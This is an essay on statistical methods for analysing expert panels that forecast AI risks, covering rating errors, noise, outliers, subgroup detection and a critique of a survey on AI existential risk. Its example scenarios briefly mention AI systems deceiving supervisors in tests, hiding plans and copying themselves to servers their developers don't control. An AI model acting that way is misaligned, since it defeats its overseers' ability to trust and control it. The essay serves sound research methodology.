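An organiser can find rating errors in a pilot by giving forecasters a test case in which all the facts are fixed. For example, the organiser could ask them to rate the severity of the harm if fraudsters who use AI steal $30 billion a year for five years, and would have stolen $25 billion a year without it.

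| What the expert counts | Loss | Level |
|---|---|---|
| All losses over five years | $150 billion | Catastrophic |
| All losses in one year | $30 billion | None (in the gap) |
| Losses due to AI over five years | $25 billion | None (in the gap) |
| Losses due to AI in one year | $5 billion | Severe |

If the pilot experts choose different levels, the wording is at fault, because the test case leaves nothing about the future to disagree about.

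Evidence from medicine suggests that clearer questions reduce disagreement, though perhaps not by much. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed how physicians judged AI answers to health questions. When a case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds that the physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high as in cases without uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. However, missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

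### Faults in the answers

Some combinations of answers can't all be right, whatever happens. An organiser can look for them by asking forecasters a few related questions, including how likely one event is if another happens (a conditional forecast).

| Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|
| A part can't be more likely than the whole | 5% for a catastrophic AI attack on a power grid, 3% for any catastrophic AI attack |
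| "At least one" can't be less likely than the likeliest item | 10% for loss of control, 6% for an AI-assisted pandemic, 8% for at least one of them |
| An overall forecast must lie between the conditional forecasts | 2% overall, but 5% if AI research is automated by 2030 and 3% if it isn't |
| More time can't make an event less likely | 10% by 2030, 8% by 2050 |

The rules don't show which number is wrong, so the organiser should return the whole set to the expert and let them decide what to change. Passing the test is weak evidence of a good forecast, because Ana's 2% and Ben's 40% can each belong to a coherent set.

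People tend to wrongly rate a detailed scenario as more likely than a broader one that includes it when the detailed one makes a better story. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to the break alone. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no forecaster's own answers were inconsistent. An organiser who asks only about detailed scenarios will miss the same error.

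Saeri and colleagues report 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but they warn readers not to infer that at least one catastrophe is highly likely. The catastrophes may well occur together, and the researchers didn't ask experts for the probability of at least one. Asking that extra question would have supplied the figure and tested whether each expert's probabilities were consistent.

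The rule about time catches experts whose forecast falls as the period gets longer, but not those who give the same answer for every period. If the risk is the same each year, a 10% chance over five years becomes 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. An expert who answers 10% for both periods implies that the danger ends after five years. It's worth asking why, because the expert may have made an error or may expect either an early catastrophe or a lasting solution. Comparing answers for different periods would also have exposed Ana's mistake, because she would have answered 2% for both one year and 25.

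Rounding hardly matters in the middle of the scale, where an expert might write 50% instead of 52%, but it matters a lot near zero. Rounding 0.2% up to 1% makes the risk five times as large, and rounding it down to 0% removes it. One expert in the 2026 study noticed that the shift between the two scenarios was about 5 points and wondered how much bias there was in choosing such a round number. If a decision depends on the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the survey should offer both as answers.

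The format can also push small probabilities up. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that people who divide probability among a list of categories lean towards giving each category an equal share. On a scale with five levels, an equal share is 20%, and the highest average chance of catastrophe in the 2026 study was 21.5%. This may be a coincidence, and the lean towards equal shares can't explain why the average was much lower for some risks than for others. To test for this bias, an organiser can split the top level in two, say at 10 million deaths, for a random half of the panel. If these experts put more points on the two new levels together than the others put on the old one, the format has inflated the forecasts of catastrophe.

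Rationales can reveal mistakes that aren't visible in the ratings. An expert in the 2026 study found it hard to imagine that harm from overreliance on AI would be only negligible or minor, and mentioned lawyers whose AI-written briefs contained invented material. The expert estimated that one such brief could easily cost $10,000. That is enough to rule out "negligible", but "minor" losses extend to $1 million, so the example supports the rating only if there are at least 100 such cases, which there may well be. The organiser should ask the expert about this instead of changing the rating, since the mistake could be in the explanation.

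An organiser can check how steady a rating is by asking the expert for it again after a few weeks, without showing any earlier answers. The later rounds of a Delphi study can't replace this check, because experts see the group's feedback in between. The delay should be long enough for experts to forget their ratings but short enough that little else changes. There can be a lot of AI news in a few weeks, so the organiser should also ask whether any of it changed the expert's mind.

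Rewording the repeated question makes the test more informative. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 language models with various instructions and scoring rules to make 880 automated raters. The raters assessed 189 interviews for signs of depression, and Lin compared the results with the participants' own questionnaires. How consistently a rater scored the eight symptoms was almost unrelated to its accuracy (correlation 0.02). Agreement across different wordings was a much better sign of accuracy (0.71). Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed 20% of the decisions about whom to flag. Human experts may be less sensitive to such details, but the same tests are easy to run on them.

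### Level, pattern and occasion

After correcting individual mistakes, an organiser can measure what kind of spread remains. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same, and divide it into three parts:

total noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise comes from some experts giving higher ratings on average than others. Stable pattern noise comes from experts consistently ranking the cases differently from one another. Occasion noise comes from one expert rating the same case differently at different times because of mood, fatigue or chance. The parts are squared because variances, unlike standard deviations, add up.

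Suppose six experts rate the likelihood of four scenarios on a scale from 1, "very unlikely", to 5, "very likely".

| Expert | Infrastructure attack | Mass fraud | Loss of control | Pandemic | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Scenario's average** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

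Every scenario has an average rating of 3, so reporting only the averages would suggest that the panel sees no difference between the scenarios. We can measure the spread by subtracting 3 from each of the 24 ratings, squaring the results and adding them up, which gives 28.

Differences in level account for 16 of the total of 28. B and E average one point above the panel and C and F one point below it, so each of these four experts contributes 1² for each of the four scenarios, or 4. A and D match the panel's average and contribute nothing. The other 12 comes from differences in pattern. When each expert's own average is subtracted, A, B and C are each left with 0, −1, +1, 0, and D, E and F with 0, +1, −1, 0. Each of these six rows contributes 2.

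Suppose the organiser asks the forecasters what a 3 means. C and F say an even chance, A and D say one in five, and B and E say one in twenty. The organiser attaches percentages to the five levels and asks everyone to rate the scenarios again. A, B and C now answer 3, 2, 4, 3, and D, E and F answer 3, 4, 2, 3. Clarifying the scale has removed the 16 and left the 12.

The new ratings also show that the experts agree completely about infrastructure attacks and pandemics. Their different uses of the scale had hidden this agreement. They split evenly between 2 and 4 on mass fraud and loss of control. An analyst could have produced the same numbers by subtracting each expert's average from that expert's original ratings, but wouldn't have known whether this also removed an opinion.

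The remaining sum of squares, 12, may still include occasion noise. Suppose the experts rate everything again after a month, and six of the 24 ratings move by one point. The average squared change is 6/24, or 0.25. Each of the two rounds contributes half of that, so the occasion variance is about 0.125. Removing the averages of the six experts and four scenarios leaves 15 independent differences, so the variance of the whole pattern is 12/15, or 0.8. About 16% of the pattern is then occasion noise, and the rest is stable. Finding out whether the stable part reflects a split between subgroups requires a separate test.

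Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, use a similar division in a statistical model of ratings such as exam marks and clinical assessments. In simplified form, the severity with which rater r judges case j is

severity = βᵣ + ηᵣⱼ

where βᵣ is the rater's general severity and ηᵣⱼ is any additional severity towards that particular case. Their model also allows a rating to depend on the case that the rater saw just before, and allows raters to become better or worse at telling cases apart through learning or fatigue. Four scenarios are far too few to estimate all this. An organiser can still randomise the order for each expert, so that the same scenario doesn't always come last.

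Calling the whole pattern "noise" assumes that the experts should have given the same answer. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, define noise differently, by comparing forecasts with events. In their model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z* is above zero, and each forecaster has an impression Z of that quantity. With Z* scaled to have a variance of 1,

bias = mean(Z) − mean(Z*)

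information = covariance(Z, Z*)

noise = variance(Z) − covariance(Z, Z*)

The covariance measures how much the impression moves with the factors that decide the event. Any other movement in the impression is noise. Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to data from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, and found that training, teamwork and selecting talented forecasters all improved accuracy partly by reducing noise.

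Suppose A, B and C rate loss of control above fraud because they have noticed real warning signs, while D, E and F rate fraud higher only because they have been reading a lot of news about scams. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's formula counts both patterns as noise. Satopää and colleagues' model counts the first as information and only the second as noise. But a researcher needs the outcomes of many questions to estimate the model's bias, information or noise, and a panel rating AI risk scenarios doesn't have them.

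### How large these differences are among health professionals

Studies of health professionals show how much the mix of level and pattern noise can vary, although none concerns risk forecasting. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who decided whether AI answers met criteria such as seeking missing context. Physicians' general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variance, and the criterion explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas equate the remaining 81.8% with pattern and occasion noise.

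That overstates the noise, because some of the remainder must reflect real differences between the AI answers. Their figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians who judged the same answer disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no judgements, the variance from disagreement is half that rate, or 0.11, which is about 60% of the total variance of 0.18. Differences in how strict the physicians were overall explain roughly 4% of that disagreement, so correcting for them would hardly have helped.

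Differences in overall strictness mattered much more among psychiatrists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Some consistently gave higher ratings than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variance that comes from differences between the responses rather than between the raters, was only 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage.

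In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by different clinical philosophies. One prioritized safety, another keeping the patient engaged, and a third the patient's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was not measurement error. The interviews make that plausible for much of the disagreement, but a psychiatrist with a coherent philosophy can still misread a scale. Three people are also too few to show how common such differences are. Even so, subtracting each psychiatrist's average rating might have removed part of a clinical judgement.

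Lin tested the effect of correcting each rater's threshold using cases with known answers. Before the correction, two reasonably accurate automated raters disagreed on an average of 40% of participants. Resetting the thresholds with questionnaire results from 40 participants reduced this to 20%. As in the invented panel, much of the disagreement came from level differences, and the disagreement that remained after correction was about individual cases. A panel rating AI risk scenarios has no such results for setting thresholds.

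### Outliers

Deleting extreme ratings can make a panel look much more united without correcting any mistakes. Suppose the organiser of the invented panel had dropped the highest and lowest rating of each scenario before clarifying the scale. This would have removed B's 5 and F's 1 on loss of control, and E's 5 and C's 1 on mass fraud. The range on both scenarios would have shrunk from four points to two, and the averages would have stayed at 3. When the organiser clarifies the scale instead, the same four ratings become ordinary 4s and 2s.

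An extreme rating can also come from the one expert who read the question properly. In the 2026 study, experts largely agreed that the sector "Accommodation, Food, and Other Services" was among the less vulnerable to AI risks. According to one comment, its vulnerability to disinformation should be high or even extreme because the sector includes civic, social and religious organisations, as it does under Saeri and colleagues' definition. Another comment mentions a 2022 cyberattack on the Red Cross that compromised the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people. Experts who gave low ratings may have been thinking mainly of hotels and restaurants. A rule that deletes outliers would remove the high ratings, even though they may fit the sector's definition better.

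A lone dissenter's rating can matter even if it is probably wrong. Suppose 19 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and one puts it at 40%. If there is a 10% chance that the dissenter's figure is the better one, a reader should put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or 5.8%, almost three times the majority's figure. Deleting the dissenter's rating, or reporting only the median, gives 2%. The 10% is a judgement that the organiser can make only after reading the dissenter's reasons.

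Deleting unusual experts' ratings may not reduce disagreement much. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, the overall rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

An organiser should treat an extreme rating as a reason to contact the expert. If the rating came from a typing slip or a misreading, the expert can correct it, and the organiser keeps both versions on record. If the expert stands by the rating, it stays in the data. When a single rating changes the result, the organiser can publish the result with and without it, alongside the expert's rationale.

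## Testing whether the remaining disagreement comes from subgroups

After the organiser of the invented panel clarified the scale, experts A, B and C all rated loss of control 4 and mass fraud 2, while D, E and F did the reverse. This split is easy to see in a table with six rows, but if 200 experts rate 24 risks, the analyst needs other ways to find out whether the same people agree with each other from one risk to the next. If they don't, the panel has many separate disagreements but no subgroups.

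### The shape of the ratings

A mean and a standard deviation can't show whether a question split the panel. Both figures are identical for these two panels of 20 experts:

| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly agreed | 2 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Split | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |

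The last column does tell them apart. It uses a measure that the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed in 1994. One version of it is

polarisation = sum of pᵢ² × pⱼ × |i − j| over all pairs of answers i and j

where pᵢ is the share of the panel that gave answer i. Squaring the share makes a large block of identical answers count for more than the same number of scattered ones. In the split panel, each half contributes 0.5² × 0.5 × 2, or 0.25. The measure reaches 1 if half the panel answers 1 and the other half answers 5. It works less well for percentages, because it treats experts who answer 38%, 40% and 41% as three separate blocks unless the analyst first sorts the answers into bins, and the result then depends on the bins. A histogram has the same problem with bins, but at least the reader can see them.

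For small probabilities, the scale of the histogram matters too. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.2%, and five others at 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If each bar covers ten percentage points, the bars hold 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 experts, which looks like one group with a long tail. If the analyst instead plots the logarithm of the odds, so that each step of 1 to the right means ten times the odds, the low forecasts lie between −3.3 and −2.7 and the high ones between −0.95 and −0.18, with a wide gap between them.

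Log-odds also suit Bayes' rule, because a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves an expert's forecast 0.6 to the right, whatever the starting point, if the expert accepts that ratio. However, the scale can't show a forecast of 0%. If an analyst replaces 0% with 0.1%, the most sceptical experts appear near the others, but replacing it with 0.0001% makes them look like a separate group.

The best-known formal test for more than one peak is probably the dip test, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985. It measures how far the answers depart from the closest distribution with a single peak. But real groups don't always produce two peaks. If two groups of equal size have bell-shaped spreads of the same width, their combined histogram has a single peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Such groups could differ by one and a half standard deviations,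 which is a lot, and no test for two peaks would detect them, however many experts took part.

Peaks can also appear without subgroups. Experts often give round numbers, so a histogram may have one spike at 1% and another at 10%. Ratings from 1 to 5 produce a spike at each value, and a test designed for continuous measurements can mistake these spikes for separate groups. If half the panel gives a yearly chance, as Ana did, the histogram will show two clear peaks.

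Even a real split on one question doesn't show that the panel has subgroups. The invented panel splits three to three on both mass fraud and loss of control, but the histograms don't show whether the experts who rated fraud high are the same ones who rated loss of control low. Even if they are, six people are too few to establish a subgroup from two questions. If the two questions were unrelated, the panel would still split into the same two groups of three in 2 of the 20 possible ways to choose three experts out of six, or 10% of the time. With 20 experts split ten to ten, the chance would be about 1 in 92,000.

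### Groups named in advance

An analyst can define groups before looking at the ratings, for example by profession, employer or field, and then compare the groups' answers. The organisers of one forecasting tournament recruited AI experts and superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records, as separate groups so that their answers could be compared. Defining the groups in advance prevents the analyst from drawing the boundary wherever the gap is widest.

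Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared professions. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree". Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The averages for seven of the statements were:

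| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Gap between safety researchers and academics, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.4 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.2 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.0 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.0 |
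| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 0.5 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 0.3 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 0.1 |

The last column shows the gap divided by the standard deviation of all respondents. A gap of 1.4 standard deviations is very large for a survey of opinions, but it isn't wide enough to guarantee two peaks.

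It also rests on very few people. The percentages Field gives for each profession fit a total of 86 respondents, which would include eight safety researchers. Every average in the safety researchers' column is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so seven of them probably answered these questions. If so, the gap of 1.7 points on the first statement has a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.6 points. Most of these researchers came from one programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the study. People who think the risks are overstated rarely apply for a fellowship in AI safety, so part of the gap comes from who applies.

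Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. With nine statements and three professions, an analyst can compare 27 pairs of averages. If the professions didn't differ and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 75% chance (1 − 0.95²⁷) that at least one difference looked significant at the usual 5% level. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 27 and require a p-value below about 0.002. By a rough calculation from Field's averages, only the gaps on whether catastrophic risks are overstated would pass. The other gaps may well be real, but the sample is too small to establish them.

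Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and he acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. Suppose 20% of a field is very worried about AI and 80% isn't. If one in five of the worried experts answers a survey but only one in 20 of the others does, half of the respondents will be very worried. A survey can therefore find real subgroups among its respondents and still be badly wrong about how large they are in the profession. Selection can also make respondents fall into two camps when the profession as a whole doesn't, if people with moderate views are less likely to reply.

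#### Two camps or a scale of concern

Besides comparing professions, Field argues that AI experts cluster into two worldviews, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites him as having identified two polarised camps. His evidence is a network of correlations between respondents' answers. For example, those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that we could turn them off and that the risks were overstated.

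But these correlations show which statements go together; they don't show whether the experts form separate groups. The three statements would correlate strongly even if concern about AI varied smoothly, with most experts somewhere in the middle, because more concerned experts would tend to reject all three and less concerned ones would tend to accept them. Height and shoe size are correlated too, even though people don't come in two distinct sizes. Field also built the network from the statements with the strongest correlations, which makes the worldviews look tidier than they would across all nine. A histogram of each respondent's average score on the tool and agent statements would be a much better way to start looking for subgroups.

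*The Economics of p(doom)* lists some well-known estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. They range from 0% for Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, but even this list has two people in the middle, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, at about 50%. A handful of famous people is not enough to infer the opinions of a whole field.

The professions don't match the proposed worldviews very well either. The statements about goals and self-preservation describe AI most directly as a tool or an agent, yet they are among those on which safety researchers and academics differ least. A policy question about when to build AGI separated respondents better than profession did. Those who wanted to build AGI soon rated the claim that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted to build it rated the claim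 1.8. But people's views about building AGI probably depend on whether they think they can turn it off.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Respondents rated how well they knew concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who knew the concepts better tended to agree less that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

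His percentages make the relationship look stronger, but the differences amount to only a few people. Of the 21% of respondents who knew the concept (about 23 of 111), 29% believed that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. That difference is roughly three people changing their answer. On the claim about turning AIs off, the difference between those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than humans) and those who didn't was larger, 15% against 41%, or about six or seven people. Even if these differences hold up in a larger sample, they don't show that reading causes concern, because someone who finds the risks implausible has little reason to read about them.

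Field directly tested the effect of reading by randomly assigning respondents one of four short texts and asking for their ratings again afterward. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Field takes this resistance to change as support for robust, distinct worldviews, but that's too much to conclude from less than five minutes of reading. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

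#### Employers and fields in the 2026 Delphi study

Larger panels can also have too few people in the groups that matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 Delphi study, had 102 experts from universities, 12 from governments and 9 from frontier AI companies. It reports ratings for the whole panel and doesn't compare these groups, but anyone can do so with the public data.

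Comparing company employees with university experts is unlikely to reveal much. Only 44% of the panel rated dangerous capabilities. If both groups did so at that rate, about four company employees and 45 university experts rated that risk. With a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points between individual answers, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a margin of error of about 26 points either way, which is more than the panel's average answer of 21.5%. Comparing the 91 North Americans with the 76 Europeans would be more precise, with a margin of about 12 points.

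Comparing experts by field is harder because an expert's field determines which risks they rated. An analyst can't compare how specialists in environmental harm and specialists in misaligned AI rated the severity of misalignment, unless the environmental specialists also claimed expertise in it. The question about top concerns is more useful because Saeri and colleagues showed every expert all 24 risks. The answers could show whether the two groups worry about different things or each mainly worries about its own subject.

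A difference between professions, employers or fields is informative, but finding none is very weak evidence that a panel has no subgroups. Suppose A, B and D in the invented panel work at universities and C, E and F at companies. On loss of control, the university experts average 3.33 and the company experts 2.67. This 0.67-point gap is only a third of the two-point gap between the real subgroups, because each type of employer has experts from both. An analyst who looked only at employers might conclude that the panel has no important subgroups.

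### Groups found in the data

The alternative is to group experts by their ratings using cluster analysis, in which a program puts experts with similar ratings in the same group. One common method, k-means, starts with provisional group averages, assigns each expert to the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes groups.

The program always finds as many groups as the analyst requests, even when the forecasts don't form distinct groups. Suppose ten experts give evenly spaced forecasts of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%. If the analyst requests two groups, the program puts the five lowest forecasts in one and the five highest in the other. The group averages are 15% and 40%, and the division accounts for 76% of the variance. A standard test of the difference between the groups gives a p-value of about 0.001. This result would look convincing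 in a report, but the test is invalid because the program formed the groups to make that difference large.

Clustering can also find the wrong groups. In the invented panel's original ratings, B and E rated everything high, and C and F rated everything low. Dividing the panel into A–C and D–F leaves a sum of squares of 16 within the groups, and so does separating B and E from everyone else. Clustering could therefore return either division, although the first reflects the pattern of the experts' ratings and the second reflects differences in how they use the scale. Subtracting each expert's average before clustering removes those differences.

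Latent class models allow for uncertainty about which group each expert belongs to. They assume that each expert belongs to an unobserved class and that each class has its own probability of giving each answer. Suppose there are two equally large classes. Experts in the first class have a 90% chance of rating loss of control "high" and a 20% chance of rating fraud "high". In the second class, these probabilities are reversed. The probability of rating loss of control high and fraud low is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the first class and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 in the second. By Bayes' rule, an expert who gives those answers belongs to the first class with a probability of 0.72/0.74, or 97%. For an expert who rates both high, the probability is 50%, but k-means would still put that expert in one of the groups.

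The analyst can also fit a model with a single class and check whether adding a second improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Unlike k-means, this method can therefore lead the analyst to conclude that there are no subgroups. But it needs a lot of data, because with 24 risks and five possible answers for each, a two-class model has 193 probabilities to estimate. It can also split a smooth range of opinion into a few classes with low, medium and high concern, because it doesn't allow experts within a class to differ by degree.

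Q methodology, which William Stephenson introduced in the 1930s, suits smaller panels. Each participant sorts cards listing statements or risks into piles, for example from "least concerning" to "most concerning", with a fixed number of cards in each pile. The analyst correlates the participants' sorts to find groups who sorted the cards alike, and interviews some of them about their reasons. The fixed pile sizes prevent anyone from rating every risk high, but they also prevent an expert who thinks all the risks are negligible from saying so. A handful of participants also can't show how common each viewpoint is. Saeri and colleagues decided against asking for a full ranking of their 24 risks, partly because experts in the pilot found ranking beyond the top few artificial. Sorting cards into piles is less demanding, but many of the choices in the middle piles may still be arbitrary.

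All these methods are harder to use if experts choose what to rate. In the 2026 study, the average expert claimed expertise on eight or nine risks. If everyone had chosen independently, a typical pair would have had only about three in common, which is too few to tell whether they rank the severity of risks similarly. The ratings of vulnerability and responsibility are more promising, because there were 28 of them for each risk. An organiser who plans to look for subgroups should have every expert rate a small common set of scenarios, whatever their field.

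### Whether the experts share one answer key

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they can't check answers against an outcome. A researcher who asks villagers to classify diseases may not know which answers their culture accepts or which villagers know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from respondents' agreement with one another. Their method, cultural consensus theory, also tests whether respondents share a single set of answers, which matters most for an expert panel.

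The theory makes three assumptions. There is one answer key for everyone, people answer independently, and each person is equally likely to know the answer to every question. Call this probability person i's competence, Dᵢ. Someone who doesn't know an answer guesses among the L options. Two people then give the same answer with a probability of

M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

because they match for certain if both know the answer, and otherwise match only by luck. Solving for the competences gives

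DᵢDⱼ = (L × M − 1)/(L − 1)

Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. Two of the students gave the same answer to 34 questions, so M was 0.85 and the product of their competences was 0.70. One product can't show which student knew more, but 41 students form 820 pairs, which is more than enough to estimate 41 competences. These estimates, made without the correct answers, correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. Romney and colleagues then gave more weight to the answers of more competent students and recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions.

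The method got a question about the film *Spartacus* wrong because most of the students believed that its star was called Burton. On a panel about AI, "competence" can therefore mean only closeness to the answers that the panel shares. If the panel shares a mistake, the members who make it most consistently will be rated the most competent.

To test for a single answer key, the analyst runs a factor analysis, which looks for patterns in how people agree. Each pattern, or factor, has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. Each person has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely and in which direction they follow it. If everyone shares one key, the first factor's eigenvalue should be several times larger than the next, and all the loadings on the first factor should be positive. In the students' data, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71,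 and all the loadings were positive.

For ratings from 1 to 5, analysts can use the correlations between experts' ratings instead of the proportion of matches. In the invented panel, the ratings of A, B and C correlate at +1 with one another, as do those of D, E and F, and every correlation between the two trios is −1. The first eigenvalue is 6 and the other five are 0, so a single factor accounts for all the variance. An analyst who checked only the eigenvalues would report a perfect consensus, even though the panel is split into two opposing groups. The split is visible in the loadings, which are +1 for A, B and C and −1 for D, E and F.

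The test would produce other results if the two groups in this example were merely different instead of exact opposites. For two groups of three, with complete agreement within each group and a correlation of r between the groups, the two largest eigenvalues are 3(1 + r) and 3(1 − r), and the second is larger when r is negative.

| Correlation between the groups | First two eigenvalues | Loadings on the first factor | Result of the test |
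|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 and 0 | Opposite signs | No shared key |
| 0 | 3 and 3 | No single first factor | No shared key |
| 0.6 | 4.8 and 1.2 | All positive | Shared key |
| 1 | 6 and 0 | All positive | Shared key |

The panel in the third row passes the test because its first eigenvalue is four times the second and all its loadings on the first factor are positive, but it still contains two groups. The groups agree about most of the ranking and differ consistently about the rest. This difference appears in the second factor, where one group has positive loadings and the other has negative ones. That factor is worth checking even when a panel passes, especially if the groups differ on the scenarios that matter for a decision.

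Four scenarios can illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few for a real analysis. If two experts drew their four ratings at random from a bell curve, the ratings would still have a 20% chance of correlating above 0.8 or below −0.8. With 24 scenarios, a correlation that strong would almost never happen by chance.

In a Delphi study, the analyst should use the first-round ratings, because later ones violate the assumption that people answer independently. First-round answers aren't perfectly independent either, since experts read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues. Resnick and colleagues warn that the common assumption of independent errors often fails. As an example of groups with different keys, they describe liberal and conservative raters, who may judge the tone of political content by standards that are consistent within each group but differ between them.

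Later versions of the theory allow for this. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes a model for continuous ratings in which different groups can have different answer keys, and *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) applies an extension of it to the public's views on AI. In simplified form, the rating that expert i gives to scenario k is

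rating = shiftᵢ + scaleᵢ × (key of i's group for k + error)

The shift is the expert's level difference, and the scale accounts for experts who use only the middle of the range or jump between its ends. Applied to the invented panel's original ratings, the model could assign B and E a shift of +1 and C and F a shift of −1, and find the two keys without anyone clarifying the question. Finding out whether B's shift is a habit or an opinion would still require asking B.

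Whichever method suggests the subgroups, the best way to check them is to see whether they predict new ratings. The analyst can form the groups using half of the scenarios and compare their ratings of the other half. The organiser of the invented panel has no spare scenarios, but could write more. If A, B and C rate loss of control high because they are particularly worried about autonomous systems, they should also give higher ratings than D, E and F to a scenario in which an AI system copies itself to servers its developers don't control. Six experts can split evenly into high and low raters in 20 ways, and only one of these puts A, B and C together on the high side. If the same split appears on a second new scenario about autonomous systems, chance becomes a poor explanation, and the organiser has good reason to ask what those three believe about such systems that the others don't.

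## Tracing a subgroup's ratings to its assumptions about evidence

Even if A, B and C rate every new scenario about autonomous systems higher than D, E and F do, the organiser still won't know why. Asking the experts is a good start, but they give many reasons for a rating, and the other subgroup may accept most of those reasons. The organiser needs to find a belief that one subgroup holds and the other rejects, and that affects their ratings.

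### Sorting the reasons in the rationales

A rationale usually mixes several kinds of claim. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, sort the premises of an argument into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two rationales from the invented panel might look like this after sorting:

| Type of premise | Expert A on loss of control | Expert D on loss of control |
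|---|---|---|
| Fact | AI systems have deceived their supervisors in tests | The same |
| Forecast | Companies will soon let AI systems work unsupervised for weeks | Companies will keep people checking the work |
| Causal claim | The more capable a system is, the better it hides its plans | The more capable a system is, the better it follows instructions |
| Definition | Control is lost when nobody can shut the system down | The same |
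| Value | Any such loss is unacceptable | The same |

A and D differ over the forecast and the causal claim, so neither a clearer definition nor telling D about the tests would help. One of these differences may depend on the other. Perhaps D expects companies to keep checking only because D thinks that checks will go on working. If so, settling the causal claim would also settle the forecast. Koçak and colleagues would then call the disagreement over the causal claim a root and the one over the forecast a derivative. The organiser should look for evidence on the roots.

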